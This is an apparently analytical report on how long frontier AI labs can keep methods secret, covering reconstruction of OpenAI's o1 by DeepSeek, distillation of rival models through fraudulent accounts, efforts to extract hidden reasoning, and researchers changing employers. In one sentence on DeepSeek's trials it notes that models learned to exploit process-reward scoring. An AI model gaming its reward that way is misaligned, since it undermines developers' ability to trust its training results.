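There have been exceptions. According to Shlegeris, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla result before DeepMind published it. OpenAI also had a long lead in using reinforcement learning to train models that reason step by step. It had an early version by November 2023 and released o1 in September 2024. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew the method.

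This testimony is useful because Shlegeris talks to lab employees all the time, but that also makes Shlegeris much better informed than most outsiders. The estimate measures how useful the information is for safety research, whereas a competitor would care more about data mixes and training settings, which Shlegeris considers unimportant for safety. Shlegeris also notes that open-weight developers probably trained their models partly on the outputs of closed ones. If so, the gap in methods is larger than the small gap in performance suggests. Insiders' advantage could grow if one company used AI to speed up its research and pulled far ahead, because it would then have less reason to release its best models quickly.

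### From a multiplier to months

A multiplier can be converted into a delay. Suppose two labs have the same compute and the same methods, except that the leader has a secret worth a factor of m. Each lab's effective compute grows by a factor of g every year. If the rival has effective compute E today, the leader has mE. After t years the rival has E × gᵗ, so it reaches the leader's present level when

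E × gᵗ = mE

t = ln(m) / ln(g) years

The leader moves on in the meantime, so the rival stays t years behind until it learns the secret or finds something equally good.

For a secret worth a factor of 3, the delay is 12 months if g is 3 and about 5.3 months if g is 12. These values of g are illustrative. A g of 3 could describe labs whose methods become three times as efficient each year while their compute stays the same, and g could be 12 if they also quadruple their compute each year.

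| Value of the secret (m) | Delay if g = 3 | Delay if g = 12 | Delay if g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.0 months | 0.9 months | 0.6 months |
| 2 | 7.6 months | 3.3 months | 2.1 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 5.3 months | 3.4 months |
| 10 | 25 months | 11 months | 7.1 months |

The growth of compute is the better known part of g. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of frontier language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year, so training compute may not keep growing this fast.

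Estimates of the efficiency gain differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that, apart from the transformer itself, the core training algorithm has improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measured how capability rises with compute within three generations of Meta's Llama models, and attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods and data. It estimated a sixfold gain each year, with a range from 1 to 50. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looked at the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute, including levels that other models had reached long before.

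The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The lowest leaves out gains from better data, and the highest includes small models that may have been trained on the outputs of larger ones. Some gains also depend on scale, so part of what looks like yearly progress in methods would disappear if compute stopped growing.

If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, g is 15, and a secret worth a factor of 3 delays a rival by 4.9 months. With Epoch AI's guess of a tenfold efficiency gain, g is 50 and the delay is 3.4 months. If compute grew only 2.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, the same secret would delay a rival by 6.5 months, so slower growth in compute would make each secret last longer.

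The formula can also be used to calculate the value of withheld information from the length of a lead. If a competitor's disadvantage were the 2.5 months that Shlegeris estimated for safety researchers, the missing information would be worth a factor of 1.7 when g is 12, or 2.3 when g is 50. To stay a year ahead of an equal rival, a lab would need secrets worth a factor of g in total, which is 12 or 50 in these cases. According to Amodei, labs only occasionally find even a tenfold improvement. A lab could combine several smaller secrets, but the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that together they would be worth less than the product of their separate values.

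Actual delays can be longer or shorter. A rival that learns a secret still has to use it in a new training run, which Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) assumes would take about three months. The formula also assumes equal compute, so it needs adjustment for the rivals described in the same article, which have a tenth of the leaders' compute.

OpenAI's method for training reasoning models is the closest thing to a historical example. If the method was worth a factor of 10 in compute, an otherwise equal rival without it would have stayed 11 months behind when g is 12, or seven months behind when g is 50. DeepSeek released R1 about 14 months after OpenAI had its early version, but only 4.3 months after o1-preview came out. These gaps don't really test the formula, because DeepSeek had less compute than OpenAI and caught up by developing a similar method itself.

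## Independent discovery and reconstruction from public clues

A lab that doesn't know a rival's method can still arrive at it, or at something equally good, in three ways. In independent discovery, researchers find a method without knowing that anyone else has it. In a prompted search, they look for a method because a rival has shown that the result is possible. In reconstruction, they infer how the rival's method works from hints, such as a short announcement or the behavior of a product. Real cases often mix these, but secrecy affects each one differently. A lab can't stop independent discovery by keeping quiet. It can avoid prompting a search only by hiding what it has achieved, which is hard to do while selling the result. Withholding details mainly hinders reconstruction.

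### Why an announcement alone helps rivals

Most research ideas fail, and researchers usually can't tell whether an idea is bad or they have not yet found the right version of it. Suppose a lab gives an idea a 10% chance of being workable, and each serious attempt at a workable idea succeeds 30% of the time. After five failures, the chance that the idea is workable has fallen to

0.1 × 0.7⁵ / (0.1 × 0.7⁵ + 0.9) ≈ 1.8%

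A sixth attempt would have only about a 0.5% chance of success, so the lab would probably give up. But if a rival has meanwhile shown that the idea works, the sixth attempt still has a 30% chance. These numbers are invented, but an announcement can matter for the same reason even if it contains no technical details, because rivals learn from it which direction is worth more effort.

Epoch AI calls these "four minute mile" effects. Roger Bannister first ran a mile in under four minutes in May 1954, and John Landy beat Bannister's time less than seven weeks later. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's existence and results sped up work at DeepMind and Google by six months, which is an example of the same effect.

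### What OpenAI revealed about o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), published with o1-preview on September 12, described the general method behind the company's first reasoning model in a few sentences. The company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. The model did better with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning before it answered. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and the full o1 solved 74%. OpenAI also published several examples of o1-preview's reasoning.

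OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, the problems it was trained on, the learning algorithm or how it scored the model's attempts. It also hid the raw chain of thought from users and showed them a summary. It gave several reasons, including user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the model's unaltered reasoning for signs of manipulation. Willison complained in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that programmers had to pay for this text without being able to read it.

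### Clues before and after the release

Public research had pointed toward reasoning models for years. In 2022 Google researchers showed that language models solved more problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps. The same year, a method called STaR fine-tuned a model on its own reasoning when that reasoning led to the right answer. In 2023 OpenAI published a paper on process rewards, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Cloutier and colleagues consider that paper and OpenAI's hiring of Noam Brown, known for his poker-playing programs, early signs of the company's plans. They write that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on using more compute when answering.

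Some information also leaked. In November 2023, during a leadership crisis at OpenAI, news reports described an internal project called Q* that could solve certain mathematical problems. Rumors about a successor, Strawberry, followed in 2024.

Some of the clues were misleading. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, published an early reconstruction, *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, in September 2024. He thought that OpenAI had trained o1 with process rewards, and that the model generated several candidates for each step and chose among them. He expected an open copy to be harder to make than a copy of ChatGPT had been.

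By December Lambert had changed position. In *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, Lambert argued that OpenAI could have built o1 using reinforcement learning on a very large set of problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, without a step-by-step search or a reward for every step. Lambert's team had trained a model called Tülu 3 with rewards for correct answers, and when they let the training run unusually long, the model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that".

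OpenAI did not confirm either account. But a competitor doesn't need to find the leader's exact method, only one that works about as well.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) described such a method in detail. They started from the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3 and gave it problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and software compared each final answer with the known solution or ran the model's code against tests. They rewarded the model for correct results and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but did not score the reasoning itself.

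The learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compared each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

For example, if four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point, and the other 12 earn 0, each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to produce text like the correct answers and less likely to produce text like the wrong ones. The usual algorithm, PPO, needs a second model of similar size to predict rewards. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and compute.

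The first result was R1-Zero, which learned without any human examples of reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became longer, and it used words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" five to seven times as often as at the start. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

To make R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on thousands of more readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning again. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions, and fine-tuned the base model on these and about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. A final round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, compared with 79.2% for the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December 2024.

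Training R1-Zero and R1 from the base model cost about $294,000 at rental prices, using 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours for R1-Zero and 80 hours for R1. The $294,000 excludes the base model, which cost about $6 million, and the earlier experiments, some of which failed. Reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve AIME results in models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, and began to work well only when the team moved to models with 32 billion or more.

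DeepSeek also tried process rewards and a tree search like the one in DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. The team found it hard to define a single reasoning step or judge whether it was correct, and models learned to exploit the scoring. Tree search had to handle far more possible continuations than in a board game. These methods were close to the ones Lambert had first suspected behind o1, so a lab that trusted the early reconstructions could have lost months. Guo and colleagues did not say when these attempts failed, so it is unclear whether o1's success encouraged DeepSeek to keep going.

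### The labs that followed

Six other developers released reasoning models within six months of o1-preview.

| Model | Developer | Release | Weeks after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | November 20, 2024 | 10 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | November 28, 2024 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | December 19, 2024 | 14 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 20, 2025 | 19 |
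| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | January 20, 2025 | 19 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 17, 2025 | 23 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 24, 2025 | 24 |

The earliest attempts to reproduce o1 did not match it. QwQ solved 50% of the AIME problems, slightly more than o1-preview's 45%, but scored only 54.5% on the science test GPQA Diamond, where o1-preview scored 73.3%.

Ten weeks is very little time to start from nothing, but DeepSeek already had an algorithm and a team with relevant experience, having published GRPO in a February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. The release of o1 probably led labs to put more compute and people into work they had already begun. Moonshot's report on Kimi k1.5, which came out on the same day as R1, also described reinforcement learning without tree search or process rewards. Two labs reached similar simple methods at about the same time, which suggests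 the approach was not very hard to find once researchers knew it was worth looking for.

R1's publication then made the search unnecessary. Anyone could read the main settings and the list of failures, and download the weights of R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models trained on R1's outputs. Within days, researchers at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a 3-billion-weight model for less than $30, though only on a simple number game. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who reviewed the *Nature* version, said in Science News's *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", so others could check and improve its algorithms. Huan Sun of Ohio State University thought R1 might have inspired almost all the research on reinforcement learning in language models in the first part of 2025.

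OpenAI and Google could read the paper too. Epoch AI points out that spillovers go in both directions, so a paper from a follower does not necessarily help other followers catch up with the leaders.

### How much of R1 was independent

Soon after R1's release, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models (Fortune, 2025). DeepSeek's researchers told the *Nature* referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the base model's training data came from the web, where some pages contained many answers written by those models.

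Outside experts mostly found this plausible. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Sun said the rebuttal was as convincing as anything a publication could offer. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, could not be completely sure, but he thought other labs' replications showed that the recipe worked well enough without OpenAI's examples.

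DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before anyone could have collected outputs from o1. The resulting model solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's fine-tuned version. This shows that the method can improve a model's reasoning without text from o1. But the model scored far below R1, and the experiment can't show what was in R1's training data.

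Even if DeepSeek copied no outputs, it might not have built R1 when it did without o1's example. R1's algorithm was DeepSeek's own and predated o1. But by the time DeepSeek released R1, it had known for four months that a reasoning model could work very well and that OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to build one. R1 is good evidence that a capable rival can work out the details of a secret method after a product launch, but weak evidence that DeepSeek would have found the method as soon if OpenAI had stayed silent.

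### The reconstruction of AlphaFold 2

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Epoch AI reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

DeepMind announced its results on November 30, 2020, at CASP14, a contest in which entrants predict protein structures that are not yet public. It did not publish the full paper and code until July 2021. In the meantime, other researchers had the contest results, a short abstract and a talk that outlined the design. They knew the network used attention, passed information back and forth between the protein's sequence and a map of distances between its amino acids, and learned to produce the final coordinates directly.

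Minkyung Baek, David Baker and their colleagues at the University of Washington tested combinations of these ideas and added some of their own. They posted a paper on their system, RoseTTAFold, in June 2021. The system was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but clearly better than earlier methods, and the team had much less computing power than DeepMind.

The outline of the design gave them more to work with than an announcement alone would have. They also had a free public database of known protein structures to train on, and the contest provided a clear test of success. A rival trying to reconstruct a modern language model has to collect or buy much of the data and may need far more compute to find out whether a guess is right.

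### Weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced mathematical weaknesses in internet cryptography that their researchers had found "separately". This may be closer to independent discovery, but the companies did not say whether they had found the same weakness or whether either knew about the other's work at the time. Both were testing unreleased models on cryptography, so they could plausibly have made similar progress without sharing anything.

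Although the announcement omits the methods, other researchers can learn from it that AI models can help find serious weaknesses in algorithms that people have studied for years. They can also learn that the new post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, do not share these weaknesses. This suggests that the affected algorithms are among the older ones that the new standards are meant to replace.

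Anthropic and OpenAI evidently thought this much was worth revealing to persuade organizations to switch. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are strengthening safeguards so that their models don't help people develop new attacks. They plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027. They seem to regard secrecy as a way to give defenders time, not as permanent protection.

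### If a lab announced nothing

A rival that knows a method exists still needs months to find out what works and train a new model. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so they still need to experiment even though they can learn from the leaders.

When a lab uses a method only internally, rivals have no public clues from which to reconstruct it. Suppose a lab makes a breakthrough as important as reasoning models in January, uses it only in models for its own staff, and nobody leaks it. Rivals see no new test scores or product, so they have no particular reason to persist with the idea after a few failures. If they have a combined 5% chance of discovering it each month, the chance that none of them has found it after t months is 0.95ᵗ, which is 54% after one year and 29% after two. If the lab had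 instead released a product in January, and rivals had followed as quickly as they followed o1, several would have had comparable models by the summer.

The 5% rate is an assumption, and the true rate would vary with the method. It would be higher if many labs were already working on similar ideas, or if growing compute made the method's advantage easier to notice.

Despite the leaks about Q*, no competitor released a comparable model in the ten months between OpenAI's early reasoning model and the release of o1-preview, but six did in the next six months. This fits the view that silence can delay competitors, because rumors persuade them much less than a working product does. It does not prove that the release made the difference, since base models were also improving and some labs might have succeeded by early 2025 anyway.

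A lab that keeps its best model private to hide how it works can't earn money from selling access to it. The lab could instead sell the model without explaining how it was improved, though this would hide some methods better than others. Anyone using o1 could see that it spent a long time thinking before it answered, which revealed much of the idea. If a lab improves a model by choosing better training data, customers may see only that the answers are better.

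## Training on a rival's outputs

Customers can also use a model's answers as training data. In distillation, developers train a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually stronger. The student can acquire some of the teacher's abilities even if nobody outside the teacher's lab knows how the lab produced them.

### How distillation works

The developers first write prompts that call for the ability they want, such as programming problems. They send the prompts to the teacher, collect its answers and discard the bad ones. Then they fine-tune the student to reproduce the rest, one token at a time. For a prompt x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T, training reduces

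loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token, based on the prompt and the answer so far. A token to which the student gives a probability of 10% adds 2.3 to the sum, and one to which it gives 90% adds only 0.1. Over many examples, the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written, including the intermediate steps if the examples contain them.

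In the original form of distillation, a student model learns from the probabilities a teacher model gives to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to their models usually show only the text, so outsiders train on that. Epoch AI considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for training on text alone, but most people use it.

A dataset of a rival's outputs can be small. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

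Anyone who reads DeepSeek's paper on R1 can apply its training procedure to a larger model or a new subject. A team that has only R1's answers can train another model to imitate its reasoning, but doesn't learn how DeepSeek rewarded R1 or which approaches failed. It also has to collect new answers whenever a better model to copy appears. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

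Keeping methods secret does not prevent distillation. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI left out almost everything about how it built the model, yet Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. They didn't need the missing details because they could train on the models' answers, which OpenAI was selling.

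### Permitted and forbidden uses

Labs routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. They can also distill other companies' models with permission, and DeepSeek's license for R1 explicitly allows this.

The dispute is about companies that distill a rival's model without permission. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms have a similar restriction. A customer who breaks these terms may be in breach of contract, but distillation itself is not illegal, according to AsiaOne. Several AI experts objected to American accusations of theft, pointing out that a model's outputs are not copyrighted (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). US officials told Chinese regulators in July 2026 that some of the activity could still be intellectual property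 theft.

### The accusations and the replies

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so by its account the three companies had broken its terms and evaded its access limits. SCSP, an American think tank on technology and national security, reports in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that Anthropic made a similar accusation in June against operators affiliated with Alibaba, involving almost 25,000 accounts.

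| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive topics |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Work as an agent, programming, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming as an agent, use of software tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning as an agent, software engineering, long tasks |

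Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that it had correctly identified the first three companies, based on technical records of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, OpenAI gave a similar account of DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives. But SCSP cautions that nobody has independently verified the counts. Providers also usually can't see what customers do with the answers they receive, so the number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much Claude's answers contributed to a finished model. Anthropic could see more of MiniMax's work because it detected the activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during this period, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

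In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made a much broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the value of data obtained this way.

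Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. The agencies list models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek had released both by January 2025, before two of the listed models came out: Claude 3.7 in February and GPT-5 in August. DeepSeek could have used Claude 3.7 for later updates to V3 and R1, but it couldn't have used GPT-5 by mid-2025. The list for Moonshot includes one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone may download. These problems make the advisory a weak source on which models were distilled into which, though they don't refute its main accusation.

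The Chinese government rejected the advisory. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) quotes the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, who attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique used by developers around the world, including in the United States, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) complained in the state newspaper Global Times that the agencies had provided no evidence. They also cited the ministry's earlier statement that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that in private talks in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against actual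 theft of intellectual property but had made no concrete commitments.

The companies have said less in public. DeepSeek's researchers had already denied that R1 learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. When a White House adviser accused Moonshot in July of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3, Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied sarcastically that Fable 5 had gone public on July 1 and K3 had launched on July 15, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Anthropic had first offered Fable 5 in June, so Moonshot may have had longer. Either way, there was too little time for Fable 5's answers to have contributed much to K3's pretraining, but enough for a round of fine-tuning.

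### How much the student gains

The clearest public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which fine-tuned several smaller models on R1's outputs. Epoch AI compared the results by model size. Sizes in the table are the number of weights a model uses for each token. R1 has 671 billion weights in total.

| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
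| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came fairly close to R1 with about a twentieth of its total weights. The smallest still did well on MATH, a set of competition problems, but scored only 33.8% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, where guessing would give 25%. Small models may be too small to store the scientific knowledge these questions require. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's small "mini" models also tend to do worse when they have to recall many facts.

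Estimates of the compute that distillation saves depend heavily on the test. Epoch AI calculated that models trained on R1's outputs needed several times less pretraining compute than other models to reach the same GPQA score, but at least hundreds of times less to reach the same MATH score. A saving on one test is weak evidence about general ability, so Epoch AI also looked for broader comparisons. OLMo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so sixfold is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer weights than GPT-5, yet people who compared their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time.

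Epoch AI called this evidence patchy and guessed from it that distillation can make training several times as efficient, but probably not ten times. Many Chinese and open-weight developers have about a tenth of the leaders' compute, so distillation would reduce their disadvantage but not eliminate it. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a tenfold disadvantage amounts to a lag of about 11 months. If distillation made training three times as efficient, the disadvantage would shrink to 3.3-fold and the lag to just under six months. This calculation assumes that the student model improves equally at everything, which the scores above make unlikely.

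A follower needs relatively few answers from a rival's model. Epoch AI reports that developers can distill R1 with around 4 billion tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. It estimates that MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens from Claude.

### Whether the official accounts overstate its role

A US official told Reuters that the government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and said that advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered.

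The timing fits the official view poorly. A chart in the SCSP report shows the gap between the two countries' best models on the Epoch Capabilities Index falling from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then rising to 9 by November 2025. If the campaigns began in late 2024, most of the catching up happened before them, and the gap grew while they continued. But the agencies wrote "at least" late 2024, so they may have missed earlier distillation. The gap might also have grown more in 2025 without distillation.

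Lambert, in *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast with Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect, argues that distillation is becoming less important as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. Answers from a stronger model are excellent material for the early fine-tuning that introduces a new skill. After that, the student has to improve through trial and error, using tasks, software and computing systems that the developer has to build. A rival's model could in principle grade the attempts, but Lambert recalled that one company's final training run had involved 20 to 40 million of them. Having a top model check them all would be extremely expensive and might be too slow. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this argument. DeepSeek used Claude partly as a grader, but even if all of its 150,000 exchanges had been for grading, they would have covered less than 1% of a run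 that size.

Lambert also doubts that the strongest model makes the best teacher. Researchers built the best open dataset of reasoning examples with QwQ-32B, an old model by 2026, and have not improved on it by switching to stronger teachers alone. Lambert said it was unclear whether even unlimited reasoning text from Claude would make the OLMo models smarter. Brand added that if distillation were enough, anyone could catch up with Kimi K3 by training on its outputs.

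Both of them think distillation has some use. Lambert believes Chinese labs use strong American models for some of their early fine-tuning, and that this might gain them "a few months on a specific domain". That could matter a great deal in a field such as programming, since open models have mostly trailed closed ones by only two to six months on public tests. They disagree mainly about whether such gains extend to a model's general abilities. The developers could settle this, but they would have to reveal what they trained on.

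### Hiding reasoning and limiting access

Since o1, OpenAI has hidden its models' raw reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage. The final answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, and a model trained on it learns very little. The reasoning contains the steps, including mistakes and their corrections, and a rival can fine-tune its own model to imitate them. Hiding the reasoning makes each answer less useful to a rival, but it also makes the model's work harder for customers to check.

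Hiding a model's reasoning is also imperfect protection. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attempts to extract the hidden reasoning that began by the first week of July 2026. Downing (2026) reports in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* that OpenAI logged 16,000 extraction requests across 4,000 accounts. OpenAI says it has since strengthened its defenses. Even when the reasoning stays hidden, a rival can still train on the finished essays and code, because paying customers have to receive them.

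Labs also try to identify customers who are collecting training data. Anthropic has built systems to detect suspicious patterns of use, tightened its checks on some kinds of account, and begun sharing information with other labs and cloud providers. According to Just Security, this had limited effect at first because new accounts replaced banned ones within hours.

By November 2026 the defenses seemed to be working better. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If that is right, Z.ai depended on American models more than Lambert's argument suggests. But this account comes from one anonymous source, and Z.ai still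 released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month. New US limits on Chinese companies' access to overseas computing power took effect on November 19 and could delay GLM-5.5 further, which would make it harder to tell how much the safeguards contributed.

One lab's defenses against distillation are less useful if its competitors sell similar models with weaker defenses. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. This is one reason the NSA, CISA and FBI want providers to share information. The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. A lab that did this would sometimes give worse answers to customers it wrongly suspected, who might not be able to tell.

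The most reliable defense is to delay release or offer the model only to trusted customers, because rivals can't distill a model they can't use. MiniMax switched to a new version of Claude within a day, which suggests that distillers begin almost as soon as a model is available, so each month of delay sets them back about a month. If a lab waits six months to release a model, and a rival then needs two months to collect answers and train on them, the rival gains those abilities eight months after the lab did, unless it develops them some other way.

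The US agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic sold to the public, but not Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected users. Anthropic could have prevented the distillation of Fable 5 by restricting it in the same way, but would have lost most of the model's revenue.

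## Researchers who change employers

A researcher who worked on a model remembers many of the failed experiments behind it, which a rival can't learn about by training on the model's answers. That researcher may start at a rival lab within weeks. Frontier labs hire from a small pool of specialists, many of them in California, where an employer can't use a contract to stop them from joining a competitor. Their movement limits how long a lab can keep a method to itself, although their knowledge helps a new employer only if it also has the compute and the colleagues to apply it.

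### What a researcher may take along

American law lets people take their general skill and experience to a new job, but not their old employer's trade secrets. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a trade secret is information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, and that has economic value because other people don't know it and can't easily find it out. A lab's source code, unpublished data mix and training settings would usually qualify. A researcher can be liable for reciting the settings from memory as well as for copying a file.

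Much of what makes a researcher valuable is not secret information in this sense. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), top researchers know which ideas are worth testing, have managed very large experiments, and can persuade other leading scientists to follow them. A lab doesn't own a researcher's judgment, even if the researcher developed it through experiments the lab paid for.

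Knowledge of failures is the hardest to classify. Suppose a researcher used $20 million of compute to test a new form of attention that worked in small models but failed in a large one, and colleagues at the next job propose the same idea. Valuable secret information can include long and expensive research proving that a process will not work, according to the official comment on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that almost every US state has adopted in some form. If the researcher describes the failed experiment, the former employer may have a claim. Merely suggesting that colleagues try something else first looks like ordinary professional advice, even though it comes from the same experiment. The lawyer Charles Tait Graves criticized the rule in *The Law of Negative Knowledge* (2007), partly because it seems to require people to repeat past mistakes. The rule is also very hard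 to enforce, since the only sign of a violation is an experiment that the new employer did not run.

Knowing which designs fail can save a lab a lot of time. In an invented example, a lab has ten plausible designs, only one of which works, and needs a month to test each at full scale. Testing them in random order takes 5.5 months on average. A new employee who can rule out five of the failures cuts that to three months, even without knowing which design works. A lab with plenty of compute could also shorten the search by testing several designs at once.

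### The authors of the transformer and GPT-3 papers

The transformer paper's eight authors had all left Google by the end of 2023. Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere (Hemmadi, 2024, *Publish or profit*). Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar co-founded Adept and then Essential AI, and Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI, where he later worked on its reasoning models. None of the companies the authors founded has trained a model that led the field. Google had already published the architecture and the code, so the authors could tell a new employer little about the transformer that wasn't already public. Their startups also had far less compute than Google.

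Noam Shazeer left Google in 2021 to start Character.AI, a chatbot company. He returned in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal that also gave Google rights to Character.AI's technology, according to Quartz (2026). He became one of the leaders of Gemini. Seven months after his return, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which immediately ranked first on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. The timing suggests that Shazeer may have helped, but Google had also merged its two main AI groups in 2023 and had more compute than almost anyone.

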